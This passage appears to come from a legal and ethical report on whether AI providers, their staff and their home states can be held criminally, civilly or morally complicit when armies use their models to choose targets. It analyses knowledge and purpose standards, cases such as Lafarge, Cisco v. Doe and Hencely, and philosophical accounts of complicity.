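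An AI provider can be certain that its system will make errors without being certain that a crime will follow. Suppose that reviewers catch eight of the ten errors, and pilots kill the other two people in the honest belief that they are fighters. Both were civilians, but an honest mistake of this kind is not a war crime under the Rome Statute, so an executive who had predicted this outcome would have foreseen the deaths without knowing of any crime. A rule that treated foreseeing such deaths as knowledge of a crime would be far too broad. Human analysts also make mistakes, so the rule would cover anyone who supplied an army with maps or binoculars and could be certain that some of its attacks would hit the wrong people.

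This can change if the provider learns about the state of mind of the people who use the model. It may learn, for example, that officers know the error rate and approve every name without reviewing it. Under the approach in *Galić*, which accepts recklessness, those officers may be committing a crime whenever a name turns out to belong to a civilian. A provider that knows both the error rate and the officers' practice may then know enough to be an accomplice. A customer's request to lengthen the list by accepting 30 percent errors is better evidence of the customer's state of mind than any test score.

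The calculation also changes if it counts crimes. Suppose credible reports show that an army deliberately attacked civilians in 20 of its last 1,000 strikes with the system. If that rate continues and the strikes are independent, the chance of at least one such attack is 87 percent over the next 100 strikes and virtually 100 percent over the next 1,000. Under the customary rule, a helper does not need to know which crime will happen, so there is a strong argument that a provider with these figures knows enough. Defence lawyers would answer that the tribunals developed that rule for people much closer to the killing. No court seems to have convicted a supplier on such statistics. Prosecutors would find it harder at the ICC, since Coco describes its standard of knowledge as strict.

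### How knowledge builds up

Prosecutors rarely find a message in which an executive admits to knowing about a crime. Instead, they show what information reached her and when, and ask the judges to infer what she knew. What she learned after the help ended doesn't count against her. In *Katanga*, the judges required that the accused be aware of the group's intention when making the contribution.

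Press reports are usually the first evidence of knowledge. Their weight depends on how specific they are and whether the executive read them. A general warning proves very little. In June 2026, for example, a group of organisations signed the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, which warned that AI in military "kill chains" risks facilitating violations of international law. An executive could have read it without learning anything about a particular customer. A report that names the unit, the system and the practice is stronger evidence, particularly if the company replies, because somebody senior must have read the report before replying.

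Staff complaints can be stronger evidence than press reports. A petition that only repeats the newspapers adds little, but an engineer who has seen the customer's support requests may give a named manager first-hand information. Courts convict people for what they themselves knew. If an engineer knows how the customer chooses its targets and a manager approves the update, neither knows both facts until one tells the other, so investigators should trace the complaint up through the company.

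Usage logs could be the best evidence, but an unopened log shows only what the company could have known. An automatic filter can flag a request without anyone knowing about it. That changes once an employee reads the flagged request and decides what to do.

A company's own rules can also show what its managers knew or intended. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes how OpenAI revised its usage policy to allow some defence work, then clarified after a backlash that its systems should not directly facilitate lethal targeting. Such a ban is good evidence that managers do not aim to help with unlawful killing. It also shows that they have thought about the danger, so waiving the ban for a customer they had been warned about would look very bad in court.

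### The letter to Microsoft

A formal letter is useful to prosecutors because it records who was warned and when. On 2 December 2025 legal groups wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith. Their letter, *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (Abolitionist Law Center, 2025), warned them that the company, its leadership and individual officers could face civil and criminal liability for helping Israel commit crimes in Gaza. It called on them to end all services that Israel was using unlawfully.

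Most of the factual claims come from press investigations. According to these, Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, agreed in 2021 to store Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft engineers, including former members of the unit, helped build a separate area for the unit. By July 2025 the military had stored 11,500 terabytes there, or about 200 million hours of audio. The letter also cites reports that the military analysed calls made near planned strikes, and that its use of Microsoft's AI products was 64 times higher in March 2024 than in September 2023, the month before the war.

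Quantities like these show a large contribution but are weak evidence of criminal intent. One source's account matters more for the mental test. He said that when the military wanted to arrest or kill someone and lacked a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the stored calls. If true, his account is evidence of the perpetrators' state of mind, which a helper must know about to be liable. But the source is anonymous, and an executive could read his account without believing it.

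After the letter, neither man can claim that nobody had told him about the allegations. It doesn't prove that either man believed them, still less that they were true. The groups write that the International Court of Justice found it plausible in January 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, has since said that the court found plausible only the Palestinians' right to protection from genocide. A defence lawyer would use such overstatements to argue that his client reasonably discounted the rest of the letter.

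The letter also came too late to make anyone guilty for help that Microsoft gave in 2023 or 2024, when the executives may have known much less. By December 2025 the company had said that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and had cut off some of Unit 8200's services. That admission may be better evidence of knowledge than the letter, though the cut-off also reduced the help that followed. The groups argue that Microsoft still served dozens of other Israeli units. To convict an executive over those services, a prosecutor would need to show that the services assisted a later crime and that the executive also knew what those units intended.

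### Wilful blindness

An executive who suspects wrongdoing may decide not to ask about it. Some legal systems treat this wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the US Supreme Court set two conditions for it. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Carelessness or a failure to investigate is not enough.

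International law is less clear. The Yugoslavia tribunal said that a commander may not remain wilfully blind to his subordinates' reports, but commanders have a duty to supervise their soldiers that suppliers do not have towards their customers. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge if she is aware of a fact, or aware that a certain result will normally follow. The article does not mention wilful blindness. ICC judges could still treat deliberate avoidance as evidence that the executive already knew, because people who order their staff to leave a file closed usually have a good idea of what is in it.

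Classified networks make it harder to judge what a provider knew. A provider is not wilfully blind merely because it cannot see how an army uses its model on such a network, since the government made the network secret and has legitimate reasons for doing so. The legal groups note that the Israeli military ran much of Microsoft's AI on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet, and infer that it was probably using them for sensitive operations. That may be right, but the air gap also makes it more likely that Microsoft's managers didn't know what the military was doing.

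Suppose two providers supply the same classified network. One asks for a regular summary of serious incidents, and the government refuses. The other receives a cleared employee's warning that something is badly wrong, and its managers respond by deleting the clause that would have entitled them to such summaries. Neither provider has seen any logs, but the second provider's managers had a specific suspicion and acted to avoid confirming it.

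Secrecy rules can also keep knowledge from the people with the power to act on it. An engineer with a security clearance may learn that planners are attacking civilians and be legally unable to tell the executive who signs the contract renewals, because he has no clearance. She may then have the knowledge that complicity requires while he does not. If she continues to do work that helps the planners, she, rather than the executive, risks being complicit.

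### Cases B, C, D and F

As before, assume that officers have deliberately attacked civilians with the AI's help, and that the provider's contribution was large enough.

| Case | What the provider's people are likely to know | Knowledge standard | Purpose standard | Group's criminal intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: ordinary commercial access | That a defence ministry is a customer | Not met | Not met | Not met |
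| C: adapted government model | That officers rank targets with the model | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| D: embedded engineer | What the engineer sees and hears at headquarters | Met for her, if she learns of the plan and keeps helping | Probably met, if she then tunes the system for that attack | Met for her, if the planners share the plan |
| F: case C after warnings | What credible and specific reports have told management | Probably met, if managers believed the reports | Depends on the reading | Probably met, if the attacks are a shared practice |

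In case B, the provider may have logs of the ministry's requests that no one has read. The answer would change if an employee investigating a flagged account found officers asking the model to identify fighters' relatives from intercepted calls so the officers could kill them. She would then know what the customer intended, as would any manager she told. If they kept the account open and the model's later summaries helped with such killings, the ordinary commercial terms would not protect them under the knowledge standard.

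Managers in case C know more than those in case B about what the model is for, but no more about any crime. They might be well aware that the ranking is sometimes wrong, but for the reasons given above, that is knowledge of errors rather than of a crime.

The engineer in case D is the person most likely to learn enough to be liable. She works beside the planners and may hear why a name is on the list. If they tell her that a man is a civilian and that they want him dead anyway, and she adjusts the settings until his house appears, she has helped knowingly. She has probably also acted with purpose on the reading in *Bemba and others*, since the adjustment had no other aim. Her knowledge alone does not make her managers at home guilty, but they become exposed to liability if she reports it and they leave her there.

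In case F the managers will say that they did not believe the reports. Their internal messages will matter, as will anything they did to check. If they asked the customer for an explanation and received a detailed and plausible one, a court may well accept that they did not know. If they asked nobody and discussed only how to handle the press, it probably won't. If the prosecutor proves that they believed the reports, and they kept supporting the system only for the money, a court applying customary law should convict them. The ICC could convict them under Article 25(3)(d) if the unlawful strikes were a shared practice in the unit that carried them out. If the strikes were the work of one officer, the managers' guilt there would depend on how the judges interpret "purpose".

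## Where a provider, its executives or its home state can be held to account

A manager who meets every legal test for complicity can still avoid trial, because each court has jurisdiction over only some defendants and some crimes. Whether the manager is tried often depends more on where the strike happened, the nationality of the people involved and which army was the customer than on the strength of the evidence.

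### The International Criminal Court

The ICC can try only individuals. The states that drafted the Rome Statute in 1998 discussed a French proposal to include companies but dropped it, so ICC prosecutors could charge a provider's executives or engineers but not the company itself.

The International Criminal Court can normally try a crime only if it took place on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one. The exceptions are when the UN Security Council refers the case or a non-member state declares that it accepts the court's jurisdiction. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members, so the strike on the school in Minab, by American forces on Iranian soil, is outside the court's jurisdiction unless one of those exceptions applies. The United States would veto a referral. Iran could accept jurisdiction, but that would also let the prosecutor investigate what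 Iran's own officials have done on its territory.

Palestine joined the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2015, and the court's judges ruled in 2021 that its territorial jurisdiction covers Gaza, though Israel has contested this. On that view, an American executive who knowingly helped with a crime in Gaza could stand trial in The Hague. The US government rejects any ICC jurisdiction over US nationals without US consent, and since 2025 it has imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and prosecutors.

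Nationality could matter a good deal for technology companies, which hire from many countries. If a California provider's British manager and her American colleague both helped with the same war crime in Iran, the ICC could try only the manager, because Britain, unlike the United States, is a member.

It is less clear whether help given from a member state is enough when the attack happens elsewhere. In 2019 the judges allowed an investigation into the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-member, because the crime was completed across the border in Bangladesh, a member. A prosecutor might try the same argument about intelligence stored on Dutch servers. That argument would be weak, because crossing a border is part of the crime of deportation, but storing data is not part of the crime of attacking civilians.

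Even where the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction, it does not try people in their absence, and it relies on states to arrest them. It must also leave a case to a national system that is genuinely investigating it. The court can handle only a few cases at a time, so a case against someone who supplied software would compete with cases against the commanders who ordered the attacks.

### National prosecutors

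The provider's home state is the obvious place to prosecute, because it has the suspects, the documents and usually the jurisdiction. The US War Crimes Act covers American nationals wherever they act and, since 2023, anyone found in the United States. But if the customer was the US military, the Justice Department would be prosecuting a company for supplying what another part of the government had ordered.

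Universal jurisdiction allows some states to prosecute grave international crimes even if neither the crime nor the people involved have any link to them. Germany's law is among the broadest, but its prosecutors may drop a case if the suspect is not in the country and is unlikely to come. The podcast *Universal Jurisdiction* (2026) is about two former Syrian officers whom an Austrian court convicted of crimes under the Assad government.

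National courts can also try accomplices. French prosecutors charged Bassam al-Hassan, a former Syrian general, with complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity over chemical attacks in 2013, according to *France charges Syria ex-general over chemical weapons use* (2026). Lebanon had arrested him the month before and extradited him to France. An executive who stays in California is unlikely to be extradited in the same way.

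A foreign prosecutor may find it easier to charge an executive as an accomplice than to charge the officers she supplied as principals. Serving heads of state and foreign ministers are immune from prosecution in other countries' courts, and lower officials sometimes claim immunity for their official acts, but a private supplier has no such protection.

### Lafarge

France, unlike Germany, can hold companies criminally liable, and its case against the cement maker Lafarge is the best available guide to how a prosecution of an AI provider might go.

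Lafarge kept its plant at Jalabiya, in northern Syria, running through the civil war until Islamic State captured it in September 2014. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *16e chambre correctionnelle* (2026) found that the company's Syrian subsidiary had paid almost 5.6 million euros to Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham, partly for passes that let its staff and lorries through. On 13 April 2026 the court convicted Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism. It sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison and fined the company 1.125 million euros, the maximum. Lafarge shares a further customs fine of 4.57 million euros with four former executives for breaking sanctions.

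Two of the defences the court rejected are relevant to AI providers. The defendants said they had been victims of extortion, but the judges found no sign of extortion in the company's emails. According to *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), they held that Lafarge could have shut the plant once it knew of the armed groups' demands. The defendants also pointed to the influence of French intelligence. The judges found that the state had not asked Lafarge to stay in Syria, and said the argument would have made no legal difference anyway. A company that sells to a foreign army with its own government's quiet approval should not count on that approval as a defence in a French court.

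The judgment is not final, because Lafarge and all eight co-defendants have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026). On 26 May the appeal court released Lafont and his former deputy, Christian Herrault, until the appeal is heard. The judges considered only whether detention was still necessary, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026). Both men had to provide security and may not leave mainland France.

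Lafarge's conviction for financing terrorism would be hard to apply to AI targeting, because the offence depends on the recipient being a terrorist group, and a provider's customer is normally a state's armed forces. A closer fit is the charge of complicity in crimes against humanity, which investigating judges have also brought against Lafarge. France's highest court upheld that charge on 16 January 2024, according to a timeline by ECCHR (2025), a legal group in Berlin, and the investigation was still open when the financing verdict came. In *Lafarge trial* (2026), the law professor Sharon Weill suggests that trying the company itself could go a step beyond Nuremberg, where American judges convicted industrialists but no firms.

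ECCHR, the French group Sherpa and eleven former employees started the case by filing a complaint in November 2016. French law lets victims and some associations start a criminal investigation this way, even if no prosecutor is willing to open one. The first verdict came more than nine years later. About 190 former employees could not join as civil parties, because French law treats the financing of terrorism as harming only the public interest.

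### The Irish complaint against Microsoft

Under data protection law, a regulator can act against a company without proving that anybody committed a war crime, which is the hardest problem in all these prosecutions. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate Microsoft over the Palestinian phone calls that Unit 8200 had stored on the company's European servers. The commission is Microsoft's main privacy regulator in the European Union because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. The group alleged that the processing was unlawful and had helped the Israeli military commit war crimes. The commission said it was assessing the complaint, a step that comes before any formal inquiry.

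EU data protection law applies to a company that processes data through its EU establishment, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. Microsoft's best argument is that it was only the "processor", which stores and handles data on a customer's instructions, and that the Israeli military was the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. Processors have fewer duties, mostly about security, contracts and records, and EU regulators have little power over the Israeli military. The calls had also reportedly left Microsoft's servers within days of the first press report in August 2025, so an order to stop storing them would come too late.

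A fine for past breaches remains possible. The maximum for breaking a processor's duties is generally 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For Microsoft, which had revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, that is more than $5 billion, thousands of times the maximum fine that Lafarge received for financing Islamic State. Regulators seldom impose fines near the 2 percent limit, but its size means that a company's lawyers may worry more about a privacy complaint than about an accusation of complicity in atrocities.

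### Cisco v. Doe

Foreign victims who wanted damages used to have another option in the United States. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise new claims under the statute, but only with great caution. The Court ended that in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on 23 June 2026.

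Of the American cases, the Cisco case had the facts closest to AI-assisted targeting. The plaintiffs, twelve Chinese nationals and one US citizen, are members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, or relatives of members who disappeared. They alleged that Chinese officials wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that Chinese engineers could not build. Cisco won contracts for the work after 2001. Its engineers in the United States allegedly designed software that identified Falun Gong members by their patterns of internet use, and kept upgrading it from San Jose. The police then allegedly used the system to find and torture people. According to the complaint, Cisco had promised in its marketing in China to help with the "douzheng", or violent political campaign, against Falun Gong.

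No court has tested these allegations. The victims sued Cisco in 2011, a trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, and a federal appeals court revived most of it in 2023. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products for repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026).

The justices held by six votes to three that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the statute gives courts power to hear cases but gives nobody a right to sue. *Sosa* had let judges supply that right if the international rule was clear enough and creating a claim was prudent. Barrett concluded that it is never prudent, because such suits always risk trouble with other countries. Even a case against an American company requires a court to examine what a foreign government did. Under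 the court's recent decisions, one sound reason to leave a matter to Congress is enough to stop a judge from creating a claim. Congress had also already provided a narrower remedy, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Because courts cannot create a claim for the violation itself, they also cannot create one for aiding it.

Three claims that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century survive: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. None of them helps someone whose house was hit by a missile.

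The justices also held, by eight votes to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The Act allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett read this as requiring a causal link between torturer and victim, whereas an accomplice may be several steps removed. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but rejected the suggestion that Congress must use particular words to make accomplices liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that a company that equips a torture chamber also subjects people to torture.

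Kagan and Jackson joined the part of Sotomayor's dissent on the Alien Tort Statute. She pointed out that the three surviving claims are not in the statute's text either, so judges must have found them in international law, and the majority never explained why judges may not find others there. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, thought foreigners could use the statute to sue Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish and French territory, a claim that is not among the three. Sotomayor also thought judges should weigh foreign-policy concerns case by case. The US government had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong for years, so a suit about it was unlikely to surprise the Chinese government. The courts had not been overwhelmed either, since foreigners had brought only about 300 suits under the statute by 2022.

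Sotomayor has the stronger argument about foreign relations on the facts of *Cisco*, but that argument would help a plaintiff much less in a targeting case. The US government has not condemned its own strikes in Iran, and it has defended Israel's conduct in Gaza, so a suit against a provider over either would conflict with official policy. Even under *Sosa*, such a suit might well have failed.

The decision does not change the law of complicity. Before the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law recognises aiding and abetting, and a French or Dutch judge is free to apply it. In the United States, Livshiz, Harkness and George (2026), in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, warn companies that plaintiffs may turn to other federal statutes, state tort law and foreign law.

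The Cisco plaintiffs are already bringing state-law claims for assault, battery and false imprisonment. In September, both sides filed briefs on whether a federal court can hear those claims. The plaintiffs argue that the Alien Tort Statute still gives federal courts power over any tort that violates international law, whichever law creates the right to sue. Cisco answers that the plaintiffs raised this argument too late and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such claims on that basis. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026), whose author joined a brief on the plaintiffs' side, adds that federal courts may in any case hear disputes between foreigners and US citizens. If the plaintiffs lose on jurisdiction, they may still be able to sue in a California state court.

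### Defences for military contractors

State-law claims matter more after *Cisco*, and so do the defences that military contractors use against them. Victims of an American strike can rarely sue the United States. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some suits against the government, excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from the military's "combatant activities" in wartime. That leaves the supplier as the only defendant, and suppliers have tried to claim the same protection as the government.

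For years, contractors successfully invoked the combatant-activities exception. In 2009 a federal appeals court in Washington held that it also blocks suits against contractors working within combat operations under military command, and other courts followed. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this on 22 April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, had failed to supervise an Afghan employee who was secretly working for the Taliban. The employee built a bomb, partly with tools he had borrowed at work, and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him and suffered permanent brain injuries, sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

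By six votes to three, the justices let his suit continue. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the exception protects the military's own decisions, and the military had instructed Fluor to supervise the man. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that states have no business regulating a war zone. He expected Fluor to defend itself by blaming the army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, so a jury would have to assess commanders' judgement.

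*Hencely* helps victims only when the contractor departed from what the military wanted, so a provider is safest when it did exactly what the army asked. Suppose an officer asks a platform for enemy vehicles near a road and approves a strike on one from its list, and the strike kills a farmer. The military chose to fire, and a court will probably treat a claim against the provider as a challenge to that choice. The claim is stronger if the contract required the provider to flag records older than a year and its software failed to do so, because the provider then broke its instructions.

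Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the government-contractor defence protects a supplier from state-law liability for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers involved. The defence gives little protection for stock products, so a provider could not easily use it for a model it sells to the army and everyone else alike. It is less clear whether the defence covers a model adapted for the army. An army can specify what a system must do, but neither side writes down how a language model should weigh one intercepted call against another, so there may be no "precise" specification to rely on. The warning condition gives providers a good reason to report their error rates candidly.

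Contractors may also rely on *Yearsley* (1940), which protects them when they carry out work that the government validly authorised. In February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously decided that this protection is a defence to liability and does not spare a company the lawsuit. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026), a contractor whose *Yearsley* defence is rejected before trial must wait until the case ends to appeal. In the meantime, the plaintiffs can demand its documents and question its staff.

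The political-question doctrine, under which courts refuse to decide matters that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress, may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Choosing military targets is close to the centre of that category. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to decide whether the United States had been wrong to bomb a medicine factory in Sudan. In 2007 another appeals court dismissed a suit against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, and the judges thought that blaming Caterpillar would mean condemning the government's decision to pay. A provider whose foreign customer buys with American military aid could make the same argument. The government can also withhold state secrets, which may leave a plaintiff unable to prove which system found the target.

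These defences have not always worked. CACI, a Virginia company, supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, and three former prisoners sued it in 2008. *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026), by the prisoners' lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights, counts five rulings in the prisoners' favour by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court accepted that judges can hear such claims even when they arise from a war. In 2024 a jury awarded the men $42 million. The Fourth Circuit upheld the award in March 2026, and Chambers (2026) noted the court's view that contractors must prove specific government authorisation to share the government's immunity.

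The men's only remaining claims were under the Alien Tort Statute, so after *Cisco* the Fourth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and ordered the case dismissed in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), decided on 28 August. The court did not reconsider CACI's immunity, but its March ruling on that question is no longer binding. The men could in principle still file other claims, but more than twenty years after the abuse they would probably be out of time.

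### The provider's home state

A state is responsible for an unlawful strike by its own forces, whoever supplied the software. It is also responsible for the work of private analysts who act on its instructions. The harder cases involve a company in one state that supplies the army of another.

Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that aids another state's violation is itself responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the aiding state committed it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) treated this rule as customary law in 2007. The commission's commentary goes beyond the article's wording by requiring that the state intend to facilitate the violation, so governments, like executives, argue about purpose and knowledge.

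A private company's sale does not in itself count as help from its home state, so anyone who wants to hold that state responsible has to identify something the state itself did, such as paying for the system, negotiating the deal or granting an export licence. The export licence is the most promising of these, because an official signs it on a particular date and the file should show what the government then knew about the customer. A government can still argue that permitting a sale is different from assisting with the strikes.

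A provider's home state may also have a duty to act under Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. The ICRC reads this as a duty to do what a state reasonably can to prevent violations, both by its partners and by private persons under its authority. On that reading, a government that hears credible reports linking a provider on its territory to violations should at least investigate, and perhaps stop the service. The United States does not accept that it has a legal duty to make other states comply. Even on the ICRC's reading, a government that tried seriously to prevent violations and failed has not breached the duty.

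Usually no court has jurisdiction to decide these questions. The ICJ hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it will not rule on one state's responsibility if it would first have to judge another state that is absent from the case, as claims about assistance nearly always require. Nicaragua sued Germany in 2024 over its support for Israel, and Germany raised this objection. The judges refused to order emergency measures, noting how far the value of German arms licences had fallen, but they kept the case and reminded all states of their duties when transferring arms. Iran would struggle even to bring a case about Minab, since the United States no longer accepts the court's general jurisdiction and has ended the 1955 treaty that Iran used in earlier cases.

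A state's own courts can be more effective. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel because of a clear risk that Israel would use them in serious violations. The Dutch supreme court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to ministers, but told them to reassess the licence. If targeting software needs an export licence, litigants could challenge that licence in the same way. However, export rules written for shipments do not always fit software that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy.

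### Cases C, E and F

Assume that the provider is American.

In case C, where officers rank targets with an adapted model that the provider cannot observe, the most likely forum is an American civil court hearing a state-law negligence claim. No prosecutor would have evidence of a guilty mind. The main obstacle is that the officers chose the target, so the claim will look like a challenge to a military decision. A family who could show that the software did not meet the terms of its contract would have a better chance. If the customer is a foreign army whose data passes through Europe, a complaint to a privacy regulator may get further than a lawsuit, though it would not compensate the family.

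The same courts are the most likely forum in case E, but the claim is stronger because the provider's own analysts located the target. If they skipped a check that the military required and sent the coordinates of a clinic, *Hencely* applies almost directly. The main obstacle is proof, since the instructions, imagery and messages are probably all classified. Analysts who knowingly sent a crew to kill civilians could also face prosecution, and the ICC could try them if the victims were on a member state's territory.

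Case F belongs in a criminal court, because it depends on what management knew when it renewed the contract. A European court that can convict companies is the most realistic forum, and a French one would have jurisdiction if a victim was a French citizen. The judges would first have to be satisfied that the strikes were crimes, but the chief obstacle would be reaching the people and the evidence, since the executives would be in the United States and the customer's army would hold the targeting records. In the Lafarge case, by contrast, the company was French and investigators had its emails. If the customer in case F is the US military itself, the executives' own government is unlikely to help a foreign court convict them.

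## When help that breaks no law is still moral complicity

An army that invades its neighbour can obey IHL in every strike. Suppose its officers use a company's ranking software to check each target, hit only soldiers, depots and bridges, and keep civilian harm low. Nobody has committed a war crime, so the company cannot be an accomplice to one. The invasion itself may be the crime of aggression, but the Rome Statute limits that crime to people who effectively control or direct a state's political or military action, and suppliers rarely do. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted the directors of Krupp and IG Farben of waging aggressive war, though both firms had supplied the German war effort.

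Many people would still blame the company. Moral complicity requires that somebody did wrong, but the wrong need not be a crime. Philosophers disagree about what counts as contributing to another person's wrong and about how much blame a contributor deserves.

### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz built much of his book *Complicity* (2000) on the bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 Allied airmen took part, and the city would have burned just as badly if any one of them had stayed on the ground. If people are accountable only for the difference they make, none of the airmen is accountable for the bombing. Kutz thinks this reasoning would remove accountability from modern life, because institutions cause the worst harms and single members rarely change the outcome.

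Kutz (2000) holds that an airman shares accountability for the firestorm because he meant to do his part in the raid, regardless of what his own bombs added. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, he calls intentional participation the "threshold condition" of accountability. What the airman owes depends on who is asking, since a survivor can demand things of him that a stranger cannot.

An engineer at a large provider is in much the same position as the airman, because the targeting platform would run about as well without her. On Kutz's account, that does not excuse her if she deliberately worked on the targeting project and the project did wrong.

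The account is weaker on suppliers who have no wish to join in. Kutz describes a bank robbery in which a dealer sold the shotgun without checking the buyer's police record, and asks whether "they" who robbed the bank include the dealer. A provider that sells ordinary commercial access to a defence ministry is in roughly the dealer's position. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would extend Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly. That covers an executive who knows what the customer is doing and only wants the money, but it may also cover every taxpayer who knows from the news what the government is doing.

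Dresden is also a doubtful argument against the view that complicity requires causation. If two people each throw a lit match into a barn, and either match alone would have burned it down, neither person made a difference, yet both helped burn the barn. Katz argues similarly that a single purchase from a company that does wrong may change nothing and still be one of the causes. If that is right, the airmen did help cause the firestorm, and there is less need for a theory of complicity that doesn't require causation.

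### Making a difference through someone else

Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that every accomplice makes a causal contribution through the principal. A man who pays a hitman causes his enemy's death, but the hitman is the killer. Help that has no effect is only a failed attempt at help. A person who lends a burglar tools the burglar never uses may have done something wrong, but on this view he is not complicit in the burglary.

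Gardner does not rule out that merely failing to stop someone else's wrong can be complicity. People usually do better to focus on their own conduct because they are badly placed to control other people's. But a provider that runs the service, reads the requests and can close the account is unusually well placed to control how its customers use it.

Kutz (2007) answered him in the same journal with *Causeless complicity*, which discusses the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 explaining why laws against torture did not protect certain detainees. Kutz thinks many of the abuses would have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and that some may have happened before they wrote, but he still regards the lawyers as morally tainted by the torture. He also imagines an accomplice who gives a burglar a second set of tools in case the first breaks. Kutz thinks the accomplice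 is complicit even if the burglar never uses the spare set, because it could have mattered.

Armies already have reason to keep a backup AI provider, and the two accounts disagree about whether an unused backup can be complicit. Suppose a ministry pays two companies. One company's model ranks the targets, while the other's sits unused on the same network as a backup. Officers then use the first model to kill a group of civilians. If the backup company meant to support that campaign, Kutz can hold it complicit in the killings. Gardner can do so only if having a backup made the officers bolder, because the backup would then have contributed.

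Gardner has the better answer. The standby company may deserve blame for being willing to help, but it is hard to see why it should be held responsible for these particular deaths if its model had no effect on anyone.

In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer offers an alternative to both, locating complicity in professional roles that depend on a wrongful organisation's principles. This may explain unease about staff far from the product, such as a lawyer whose whole job is to keep an unlawful targeting programme supplied. It is of little help in judging a company for which military work is a small sideline.

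### How much blame a contribution brings

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat blame as a matter of degree. This is more useful to an executive deciding whether to renew a contract than an account that only sorts people into complicit and innocent. They wrote partly with aid agencies in mind, such as those that worked in camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994.

Lepora and Goodin distinguish accomplices from co-principals, who carry out the wrong together. The summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives two examples from computing. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harms but may bear no blame. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. By the same reasoning, the analysts in case E, who locate the target themselves, would be co-principals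 if they knew the strike was wrong.

For accomplices, the summary sets out this formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing to the act, and knew that the act was wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, she bears no responsibility. But in place of knowledge, Lepora and Goodin also accept that she "could and should have known", meaning that she was able to discover the facts and ought to have made the effort. Her contribution counts for more if it was essential, close to the harm or hard to reverse, or if she helped make the plan. She can be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, but she is more to blame if she shares it.

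Badness is how serious the wrong is, regardless of how guilty the principal is. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim did the worse act, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. This matters for strikes like the one on the school in Minab, where the public evidence shows no crime that a supplier could have aided. Someone judging moral complicity needs only a serious wrong, such as killing children after failing to check an old record, and can then ask what each supplier contributed and should have known.

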